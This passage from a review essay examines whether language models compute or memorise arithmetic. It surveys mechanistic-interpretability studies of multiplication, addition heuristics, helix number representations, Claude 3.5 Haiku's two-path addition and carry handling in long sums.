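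The failed network also fits poorly with Zhang's account. It got only about 1 percent of its *training* products right, so gradient descent had not produced the memorised mapping from problems to results that Zhang's theorem predicts. The network neither stored nor computed the middle digits. Perhaps it needed more repetition, since it saw each product at most 60 times.

#### How it stores and retrieves partial products

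In the successful network, each first-layer head mostly attends to two digits at a time, one from each factor. It does this at many positions, including some whose own token is unrelated to those two digits, and the network uses these positions as scratch space. For example, the position of $b_2$ holds information about $a_1$ and $b_1$ from one head and about $a_0$ and $b_2$ from another.

Just before the network outputs digit $c_k$, second-layer heads attend to the few positions that hold the digit pairs used to compute it. For $c_2$, the main pairs are $(a_2,b_0)$, $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_0,b_2)$, and the carry depends on three lower-order pairs. Bai and colleagues describe the first layer as caching partial products and the second as retrieving them.

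"Partial products" may be slightly too strong for what the heads themselves supply. A head that gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other outputs approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j ,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are transformed versions of the two digits' vectors. This sum identifies the pair but isn't its product. Something later has to turn 3 and 7 into 21, and the analysis leaves open whether that happens through a formula or through a stored table of 100 digit products. Either way, the network would be following a procedure for the full multiplication.

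Three kinds of evidence support this account. The attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 test products, match it. In the successful network, changing one digit of a factor affects the answer digits it should, whereas the failed network lacks the links from early digits to the middle of the answer. A linear probe also recovers the column total $t_k$ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. But Bai and colleagues did not swap one cached pair for another and check that the answer changed in the way long multiplication predicts, so their account is less secure than the one for modular addition.

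They also found that the network represents digits with waves, somewhat like the circles in modular addition. The even digits lie on one pentagon and the odd digits on another, parallel to it. Six wave components reproduced the digit embeddings with a median $R^2$ of 0.84 and the final vectors with 0.99. Ten random numbers would give about 0.56, because the six components include the average and cover five of the nine remaining dimensions. The 0.99 is clearly above chance. They report a perfect fit with more waves, but this isn't evidence that the network uses waves, since the full set can reproduce any ten numbers.

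#### What the added training signal changed

Under ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit almost immediately, then the third-lowest later on. The loss on the four remaining digits stopped falling, even though only those digits still produced gradients. Bai and colleagues conclude that training was stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves.

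To test this, they trained another two-layer network without any written steps but with one extra task. At each answer digit, a linear readout $w_h$ from each of two second-layer heads had to predict the column total:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(w_h \cdot \text{head}_h(k) - t_k\big)^2 .$$

For 23 × 17, these targets would be 21, 19 and 3. The network reached 99 percent accuracy. It learned a similar attention pattern, and also had one head that attended to all the digits needed for a column at once.

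The obstacle in this case was training, since the same two-layer design scores 1 percent or 99 percent depending on whether training rewards it for a useful intermediate result. This goes against Zhang's claim that feed-forward layers must memorise, but it fits the weaker claim that next-token prediction on answers alone often fails to find a procedure. In both successful runs, the researchers gave the network the intermediate results of a method they already knew.

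*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the dependencies between distant tokens, to which Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty, come from writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. That network isn't a language model, and choosing the grid supplies part of the method. Still, the result supports the view that multiplication is easy to represent but hard to learn from a string of digits.

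### Shortcuts from digits to digits

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reach a conclusion much closer to Zhang's. They argue that models never learn the algorithm, only a hierarchy of shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,480 to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was U-shaped across the answer's digits. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95 percent of the time, but in the longer products their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent, the same as guessing.

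To explain this, they measured how well each shortcut could work. They kept some of the input digits, set the others to zero, multiplied, and checked whether one chosen digit of the answer was still right. In 23 × 17 = 391, keeping only 3 and 7 gives 21, whose last digit is correct, as it is for every product when the last digits are kept. Keeping only the leading digits gives 20 × 10 = 200, which has the right number of digits but the wrong first digit. Keeping 2 and 7 gives 140, whose middle digit is 4 instead of 9. Averaged over many products, the best shortcuts that use few digits predict the first and last digits of the answer well and the middle digits poorly, so their accuracy is also U-shaped.

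This account of what models learn first is convincing, but it's less convincing as evidence that they learn nothing else. Bai and colleagues' network with the extra training signal also learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and it ended up multiplying almost perfectly. We'd expect a U-shape partway through training from either a collection of shortcuts or a procedure that is still incomplete. The shortcut for the last digit is also the first step of long multiplication.

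As a second argument, Deng and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed when they altered the rule, for example to $a+b+15$ or $2ab$. Accuracy improved when they asked only for the last digit (the remainder after division by 10), rising by 26 percentage points for addition in Gemma. They explain both results by the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. But a model that calculated could add a constant just as easily, and it would also find the last digit easier because it could ignore every carry. Both results come from the model's answers alone, and Deng and colleagues did not examine what happens inside it.

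Deng and colleagues compared ways of writing out a multiplication. Models that answered directly got 73 percent right. Standard long multiplication in three steps raised this to 86 percent, and Egyptian multiplication in eight steps raised it to 98 percent. The Egyptian method uses repeated doubling, so to multiply 23 by 17, it doubles 23 four times (46, 92, 184, 368) to get 23 × 16, then adds another 23 to get 391. Two three-step methods differed by five percentage points, so the number of steps isn't the only factor. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the average entropy per step fell.

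### What written steps add

Each written token becomes an input for the next pass, so a model with 32 blocks that writes 50 tokens can apply up to 1,600 blocks in sequence, compared with 32 in a single pass. Bai and colleagues' network gets a little of this benefit even without writing out intermediate steps, because it writes its answer in eight passes and can reuse what it stored at earlier digits.

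The circuit theorem that Zhang cites specifies how much computational power written steps add. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a transformer with enough numerical precision doesn't strictly need that extra power to multiply, but written steps can still make multiplication much easier to learn.

More recent theoretical work studies how efficiently a transformer can run an ordinary program in this way. Earlier proofs had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that has to move along a tape one cell at a time. Sorting $n$ items this way can take on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps, compared with $n \log n$ for a textbook sorting algorithm. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) have the transformer imitate a computer with numbered memory cells instead. After each instruction, the transformer writes which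 cells have changed and their new values. To read a cell later, it uses attention to find the most recent value written for that cell.

A program that runs for $t$ steps on an input of length $n$ needs on the order of $t\log^2(n+t)$ tokens, or $t\log(n+t)$ if it uses only simple operations such as addition. This construction lets the network get wider as inputs get longer. A fixed-width network needs either reasoning steps made of vectors instead of tokens, or an extra recurrent layer. As with the hand-built adders, the proof doesn't show whether training finds such weights.

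In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. In a sum like 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., each extra "+ 1" changes the answer, but position encodings eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so at some length the network gives two different sums the same output. Even with perfect precision, changing one earlier token in an input of length $n$ changes the output of an $L$-layer network by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$. They also show that adding an external memory and simple tools removes the limit. The limit isn't evidence that the network stores answers, since a pocket calculator also has a limited range and still computes its results.

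In this literature, "memorise" can include calculating answers. Qiao and colleagues say that a transformer memorises a Turing machine when it gives the same outputs, even if it calculates every one of them. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, use the word in a similarly broad way, but their main result concerns storage in the ordinary sense. For some sets of $N$ questions and answers, a transformer with fixed precision needs roughly $N$ parameters whether or not it writes steps. Writing steps helps when the answers can be worked out that way, but it can't replace storage when the answers are arbitrary.

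### Multiplication with the method supplied

Zhang tested whether models can carry out a method they are given. The prompts split the second factor by place value. For 93810 × 24592, the model had to multiply 93810 by 2, 90, 500, 4000 and 20000 and then add the five results, without using tools or correcting itself.

| Model | Five digits, no steps | Five digits, guided | Ten digits, guided | Accuracy on single steps, ten digits | Errors in the final sum, ten digits |
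|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 76–100% | 18 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 95–100% | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 95–100% | 20 of 20 |

Zhang concludes that execution remains unreliable even when the decomposition is perfect. The ten-digit results do show that these models couldn't complete the task as set. Claude and Gemini also produced flawless decompositions of ten-digit problems when asked to write their own, so planning wasn't the main problem.

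But the decomposition was incomplete. Zhang describes the task as including column-wise addition, yet the sample prompt has only a single line for the sum. In the ten-digit problems, the model has to add ten numbers on that line, some of them up to 20 digits long. A column can contain ten digits and receive a carry of up to 9, and a model that writes the highest digit first has to account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet. This addition is by far the largest step in the method, and nearly all the failures happened there. GPT-4o's 19 failures on five-digit problems were also errors in the final sum.

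The obvious follow-up is to add the partial products two at a time, or column by column from the right. Zhang correctly warns that smaller steps bring new chances of error, but doesn't report trying them. Deng and colleagues' comparison suggests that smaller steps would help.

The five-digit results count against Zhang's broader thesis that instructions can't guide execution. Supplying the method raised Gemini's accuracy from 0 to 95 percent and Claude's from 10.5 to 100 percent. The samples are small, but these differences are too large to come from a few lucky answers.

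### How later training affects written addition

After pretraining, developers train chat models further. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tracked how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct added two-, four- and six-digit numbers across three stages of this further training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

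Only the final version gained significantly from writing steps, scoring 6.2 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. However, its gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison also excludes problems on which the model didn't finish within 2,048 tokens. The final version often failed to stop, so the comparison includes only 291 problems for it, against 383 for the first version.

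Dalton then gave each version the working that another version had written. All three versions were more accurate with working from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same working. So the later training seems to have improved the working the model writes more than its ability to use working. Some of the benefit may come from copying, since Dalton couldn't tell whether the versions calculated from the working, checked against it or just extracted an answer.

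Probes could read the carries about equally well in the first version of the network and the final one. Dalton tried to change the carries with interchange interventions, using pairs of sums in which flipping one incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. With a learned map, the intervention produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the first version and 12.5 percent for the final one. Copying whole activations at the chosen layer and positions failed in all 64 attempts. The carry may be spread over several places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones. This is another case in which probes can read an intermediate result, but we don't know whether the network uses it.

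Blocking attention to parts of the written work gave a more positive result. Hiding the sentence that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random one. Hiding both that sentence and the one that worked out the carry was clearly more disruptive to the final version than hiding a random pair. Apparently the model could recover the carry from either sentence. The blocking also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry doesn't account for all of the damage.

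### What success in steps shows about a single pass

Zhang's multiplication scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced. However, Dalton cites 2026 work by Bie and colleagues as strong evidence that carries remain hard even for frontier models that write out their reasoning.

Two other failures that Zhang cites are just as old and have less to do with feed-forward layers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which Zhang blames mainly on the embeddings. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but under 3 percent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, which requires solvers to discover several interacting rules. Since o3 reasons in writing before it answers, its low score doesn't measure what one pass can do. A score from one model in 2025 also can't establish a limit for every later transformer.

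When a model gets a long product right by writing steps, and the answer depends on those steps, the model and its text together have carried out a procedure. That dependence needs checking, because 82.3 percent of correct answers followed a wrong step. Getting the product right this way doesn't mean that the network could do the whole multiplication in one pass. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly couldn't, even at the length where it made no mistakes with guidance.

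Getting the right answer in written steps doesn't show how the network does each step. To write out 93810 × 90, it has to pick out the right digits, multiply them and handle the carries, one output token at a time. It could compute each digit product or look it up in a stored table of 100 entries, and the text would be the same. Failing to multiply ten-digit numbers in one pass also doesn't show that a model only recalls stored answers, because it may still compute the shorter steps that make up long written arithmetic.

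## How pretrained language models do short sums

Long written arithmetic consists of short calculations, and a model has to do each one in a single forward pass. Researchers have examined the internal workings of several general-purpose models as they answered prompts like "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning them on arithmetic. Each prompt had two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, and each number and answer was a single token. Most of the detailed analysis concerns Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 97 percent of additions, 96 percent of subtractions, 84 percent of multiplications and 92 percent of whole-number divisions.

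To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output on another sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers shifted. Few heads mattered, and three of them were used for all four operations. Each of the three copied one token to the last position: the first number, the operation or the second number. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then had a large effect at that position, and a probe could read the answer there only from layer 16 on. Yan found a boundary at almost the same depth in patching experiments on the same model.

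They measured how much of the model's behaviour the circuit accounts for, which they call faithfulness. Let NL be the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so that it equals 1 when the correct answer ranks first. They replaced every component outside the circuit $C$ with its average over all the arithmetic prompts and computed

$$F(C) = \frac{NL(C) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)},$$

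where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that averages replace every component. The result was 0.96 on average. This doesn't mean that the circuit answered 96 percent of the prompts correctly. Whenever $F$ is below 1 on a prompt, some other token outranks the right answer, though perhaps only narrowly. This circuit also still contained every feed-forward layer in full, so the figure mainly shows that the model needs few attention heads.

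Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit. Keeping only 200 neurons in each later feed-forward layer, about 1.5 percent of that layer's neurons, was enough for high faithfulness. The sets of neurons for different operations overlapped only partly.

That counts against a table with one neuron per sum. There are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, and the reduced circuit has only 3,200 neurons in later layers for all of them. The search would have missed neurons that serve a single sum, because it ranks neurons by their average effect over 100 prompts. But removing those neurons should have ruined the model's answers if it depended on them. The model could still use a table spread over many neurons, like the one Nichani and colleagues constructed, and testing for that requires looking at what the remaining neurons respond to.

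#### Working out 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, and many of the plots show a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond whenever the first number is even.

Rules like these can together determine the answer. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. The result must be even because 226 and 68 are both even, which leaves 16. If some neurons respond to results ending in 8, the candidates are 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for the narrower range of 150 to 160 leaves only 158. Each neuron that responds to a kind of result adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit, so the network doesn't eliminate the other candidates, but 158 ends up highest because it fits every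 rule.

A neuron that detects an even first number can't narrow down the answer by itself, because the result could still be odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic and found that such neurons often write information for later layers instead of raising the logits of answers. Some heuristics therefore supply inputs to others, so they don't all contribute to the answer independently.

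An automatic test sorted the neurons by type of heuristic: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. If a heuristic covers $k$ prompts, the test takes the $k$ prompts that activate the neuron most and counts a match when at least 60 percent of them fit the heuristic. By this test, 91 percent of the top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

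The threshold is much more lenient for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to that number would score about 50 percent on "the first number is even" but only about 10 percent on "the first number ends in 6". There were also many rules to try, including 83 remainders for each number, so some of the 91 percent may be loose matches.

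The ablations are better evidence. Silencing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other prompts. In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues silenced only neurons whose rules applied to the given sum. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

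Their analysis of errors explains less. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer. Too little support for the right answer is almost what an error is by definition, and the analysis doesn't explain why the contributions were too weak.

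#### How the heuristics develop

Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the heuristics from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons in the final set accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the heuristics contributed. Silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

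So the Pythia model did not switch suddenly from one method to another, as the modular addition networks did. But the finished model got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right in this test, so we may not learn much from its history about models that become good at arithmetic.

The study concludes that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but Zhang cites it as evidence for pattern storage. The paper's wording partly supports Zhang, since it describes each neuron as a memorised heuristic. However, the rule about results from 150 to 180 applies to 4,216 different subtractions in the tested range, whether or not they occurred in training.

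### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from similar models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. (GPT-J scored only 23 percent on additions in the other study, which used larger numbers and prompts without instructions.)

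They found that the vector for a number $a$ is approximately a fixed linear function of nine quantities,

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The first quantity places numbers along a line, and the others place them on circles, as in the modular addition networks, but with periods that suit decimal notation. A full turn of the period-10 circle takes ten steps, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. The period-2 circle separates odd from even, and the period-100 circle gives a rough position between 0 and 99. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

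To test whether GPT-J uses this helical structure, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in only the helix approximation of the right number, $a$. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real vector for $a$. A nine-dimensional summary of the vectors, made without assuming any particular structure, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

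In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1 percent of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the prompts, and the inputs to these neurons vary periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, the rotation procedure from modular addition.

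The evidence is weakest for the most important step, which combines two helices into a third. Adding the vectors for 36 and 59 gives the right position on the line, but the circles require products of cosines and sines or something equivalent. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward layers use trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. A table that stored a helix vector for each of the 10,000 sums would also produce a sum helix that passes the patching tests. The periodic neurons make such a table unlikely, because each neuron responds to many sums, but they don't show how the model combines the circles.

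The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for $a+b$ explained less than in the other two models, which may mean Llama also uses other methods. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the unstructured summary when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why circles are useful even though a line is enough for addition in principle. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, whereas neighbouring digits are far apart on the period-10 circle.

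### Two paths to 95

In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series about how transformers work. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to several later ones. This let them graph which features activate which others for a given prompt.

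The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

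The researchers call the features in the middle of these paths lookup table features, and say the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. So the model appears to store the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but to compute the full answer, 95.

They also explain why a separate lookup step is necessary. Before the nonlinearity, a simple neuron's response to $x + y$ is a sum $f(x) + g(y)$ of one term for each number. For any such neuron,

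$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)].$$

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No neuron of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate information about the two numbers.

According to the study, this constraint applies to Haiku's own neurons as well as the transcoder's features. It doesn't apply to gated models such as Llama. If one direction in the residual stream encodes the sum $s$, a single gated neuron can compute $\text{Swish}(s-4.5)\,(5.5-s)$, which is positive only at $s = 5$ when $s$ is a whole number. A transcoder trained on a gated model might therefore show a lookup step that the model itself doesn't need.

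#### Testing the graph

A transcoder only approximates the original model. The one for Haiku had a normalised error of about 22 percent, and the researchers grouped its features by hand. They therefore tested the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results support the view that there are two separate paths, although the effects weren't always as clear. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from the last digit of 6 + 6.

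The experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they can't show how the model chose which numbers to combine. The detailed graph covers only one sum, but the researchers found the same general arrangement when they examined connections between features across all 10,000 two-digit sums.

In a companion study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features active when it answered the sum were the same as before and showed no sign of that procedure. This supports Zhang's separate point about the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out.

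### The same features in other settings

The feature for 6 + 9 is a counterexample to Zhang's claim that arithmetic components fail on unexpected formats. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and in a column of costs that rose by a constant amount. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

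Claude correctly evaluated the expression (4 + 5) * 3 as 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards outputting 9, but in this context they also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate step. So the model can use the result of a small lookup in a further calculation.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a test similar to Zhang's rephrasing test on three Llama 3 models. They presented the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and the overlap shrank as they included more neurons.

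A model sometimes solved a problem in one format but failed it in another. When this happened, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most errors, including more than 97 percent of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. But the copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, and these late neurons write the answer into the residual stream. The repair therefore shows that the formats share a way of expressing the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the calculation.

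#### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide better evidence of a shared calculation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

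They used learned linear subspaces to swap information between prompts. When they inserted the result from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Inserting results from month questions into sums worked as predicted in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Conversely, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce February. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum, 30, in 63 percent of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

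The number 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model had stored "six months after August is February", there would be no reason for its internal vectors to contain a 14 that works in ordinary sums. This is probably the clearest sign of a procedure among this section's results on pretrained models, because it identifies an intermediate result and shows that later layers use it.

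The addition happens mostly in the feed-forward layer of block 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that work on months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers' control over the model was incomplete, because steering it to a chosen sum by changing its position on these circles required making the signal ten times stronger than normal.

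### Can heuristics add up to a procedure?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one, but the two descriptions overlap a good deal. A neuron that follows the period-2 circle of the sum looks like a parity heuristic, one that follows the period-10 circle looks like a rule about the last digit, and one that follows the period-100 circle looks like a range rule. If we applied the heuristic test to a network that used the clock algorithm perfectly, we might classify most of its neurons as heuristics.

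Suppose the model scores each candidate answer $c$ by how well it agrees with the true sum $s$ on the four circles, with equal weights:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(s-c)}{T}.$$

For 36 + 59, some of the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
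| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers closest to the right answer, 94 and 96, get low scores, while numbers that are off by ten score almost as high as the right answer. This matches GPT-J's errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 percent of its wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10, and 27.9 percent were too high by exactly 10. The circles also can't be used to tell 95 from 195, so something else has to separate them, such as the position on the line. That would explain why the patched months questions sometimes produced 114 instead of 14.

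A lost carry would also make the answer too low by 10, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among errors of −10 than among other errors. So GPT-J doesn't seem to be doing column addition and dropping the carry.

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku amount to a similar method. One looks up the sum's last digit in a table, and the other estimates the sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so combining the two results gives the correct answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The method doesn't need a separate carry, because the estimate already includes it. Despite the lookup and the approximation, it counts as a procedure because it has a fixed sequence of operations and two intermediate results.

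There are also good reasons to keep calling these mechanisms heuristics. The Transformer Circuits Thread study notes that almost none of Haiku's features represent the full answer until the very last layers, and it finds no "coherent procedural program". Some features have no obvious place in either the clock algorithm or the two-path method, such as Haiku's features for numbers beginning with 95 and Llama 3 8B's neurons for equal operands and for results divisible by 8. Training seems to have kept whatever rules helped. Nothing guarantees that the estimate is always close enough, and Llama 3 8B gets about 3 percent of additions wrong within a range where a working adder would make no mistakes.

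Redundancy does not settle whether a model stores its answers or computes them. Silencing one heuristic in Llama usually left most answers intact, whereas a step-by-step procedure might fail completely if it lost a step. But the modular addition networks clearly computed their answers, and they also combined several partly redundant circles.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics was a better description of how models compare quantities than the alternatives it tested. The paper adds that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that a model may use both.

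For short sums, the heuristics seem to be parts of an approximate procedure. Each is a partial rule, but later layers combine their outputs in a way that works across many inputs. The heuristics resemble Zhang's pattern storage mainly in that they contain small stored tables.

### Carries and longer numbers

The two-path method gets harder as numbers get longer, because the estimate must still be within 5 of the answer. For a sum of about ten billion, the error must be less than one part in a billion. Column addition avoids this problem, since each step involves only one column and a carry.

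Most of the studies above can't test this because they use models with one token per number. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar point about Gemma 2 9B. Even in GPT-J, vectors for three-digit numbers lie in a different region from those for smaller numbers.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the highest, so it has to work out each carry before it writes the lower columns.

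Let $r_1$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots .$$

Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi$ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

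In Qwen's last layer, the vectors formed one group for each output digit, with subgroups for different carries. The vectors also varied smoothly with $\Phi$, as if the model represented the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounded it. Errors were usually off by one and clustered where $\Phi$ was just above or below a whole number, where a small error in $\Phi$ changes the carry. Wen and colleagues model these errors by adding random noise to $\Phi$ before rounding.

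The picture of the groups comes from compressing the vectors to two dimensions, and it doesn't show what the model uses. The errors are more informative. When $\Phi$ is just below a whole number, a carry often depends on a long chain of columns, so a column adder might also fail. But if the next column adds up to 10 and the one after it to 2, $\Phi$ is 1.02. A column adder would handle this case easily, because the next column produces a carry on its own. A model that estimates the carry could easily make a mistake, because 1.02 is so close to 1. The error pattern therefore fits an estimate better than a carry passed from column to column.

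This resembles the two paths in Haiku, because it handles one column's digits exactly and estimates the effect of the columns to the right. It can work well on most long sums. A column's outgoing carry depends on the columns further right only when its digits sum to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten when the numbers are random. Looking two columns ahead is enough to determine the carry 99 percent of the time, so high accuracy on random sums can't show that a model handles carries systematically. A better test is a pair like 4444 + 5555 = 9999 and 4445 + 5555 = 10000, where changing a units digit changes every digit of the answer.

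So far, researchers intervening on pretrained models haven't found a systematic carry either. Dalton reviewed this research in 2026 and found no study that had identified a component able to change one digit of an answer and correctly update the resulting carry. Most of the studies didn't include problems with carries. Baeumel and colleagues could change a single digit of a sum by patching, but the carries did not adjust properly.

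*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that the training data of large pretrained models never required them to learn a systematic carry. In that paper, a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, did learn to represent the incoming carry at the positions of the spaces.

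## Separating memory from computation in trained models

Tracing how a model does one kind of sum is slow and reveals little about the rest of the network. A coarser approach is to try to separate memorised content from general skills across the whole model. If the two are stored in different weights, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other.
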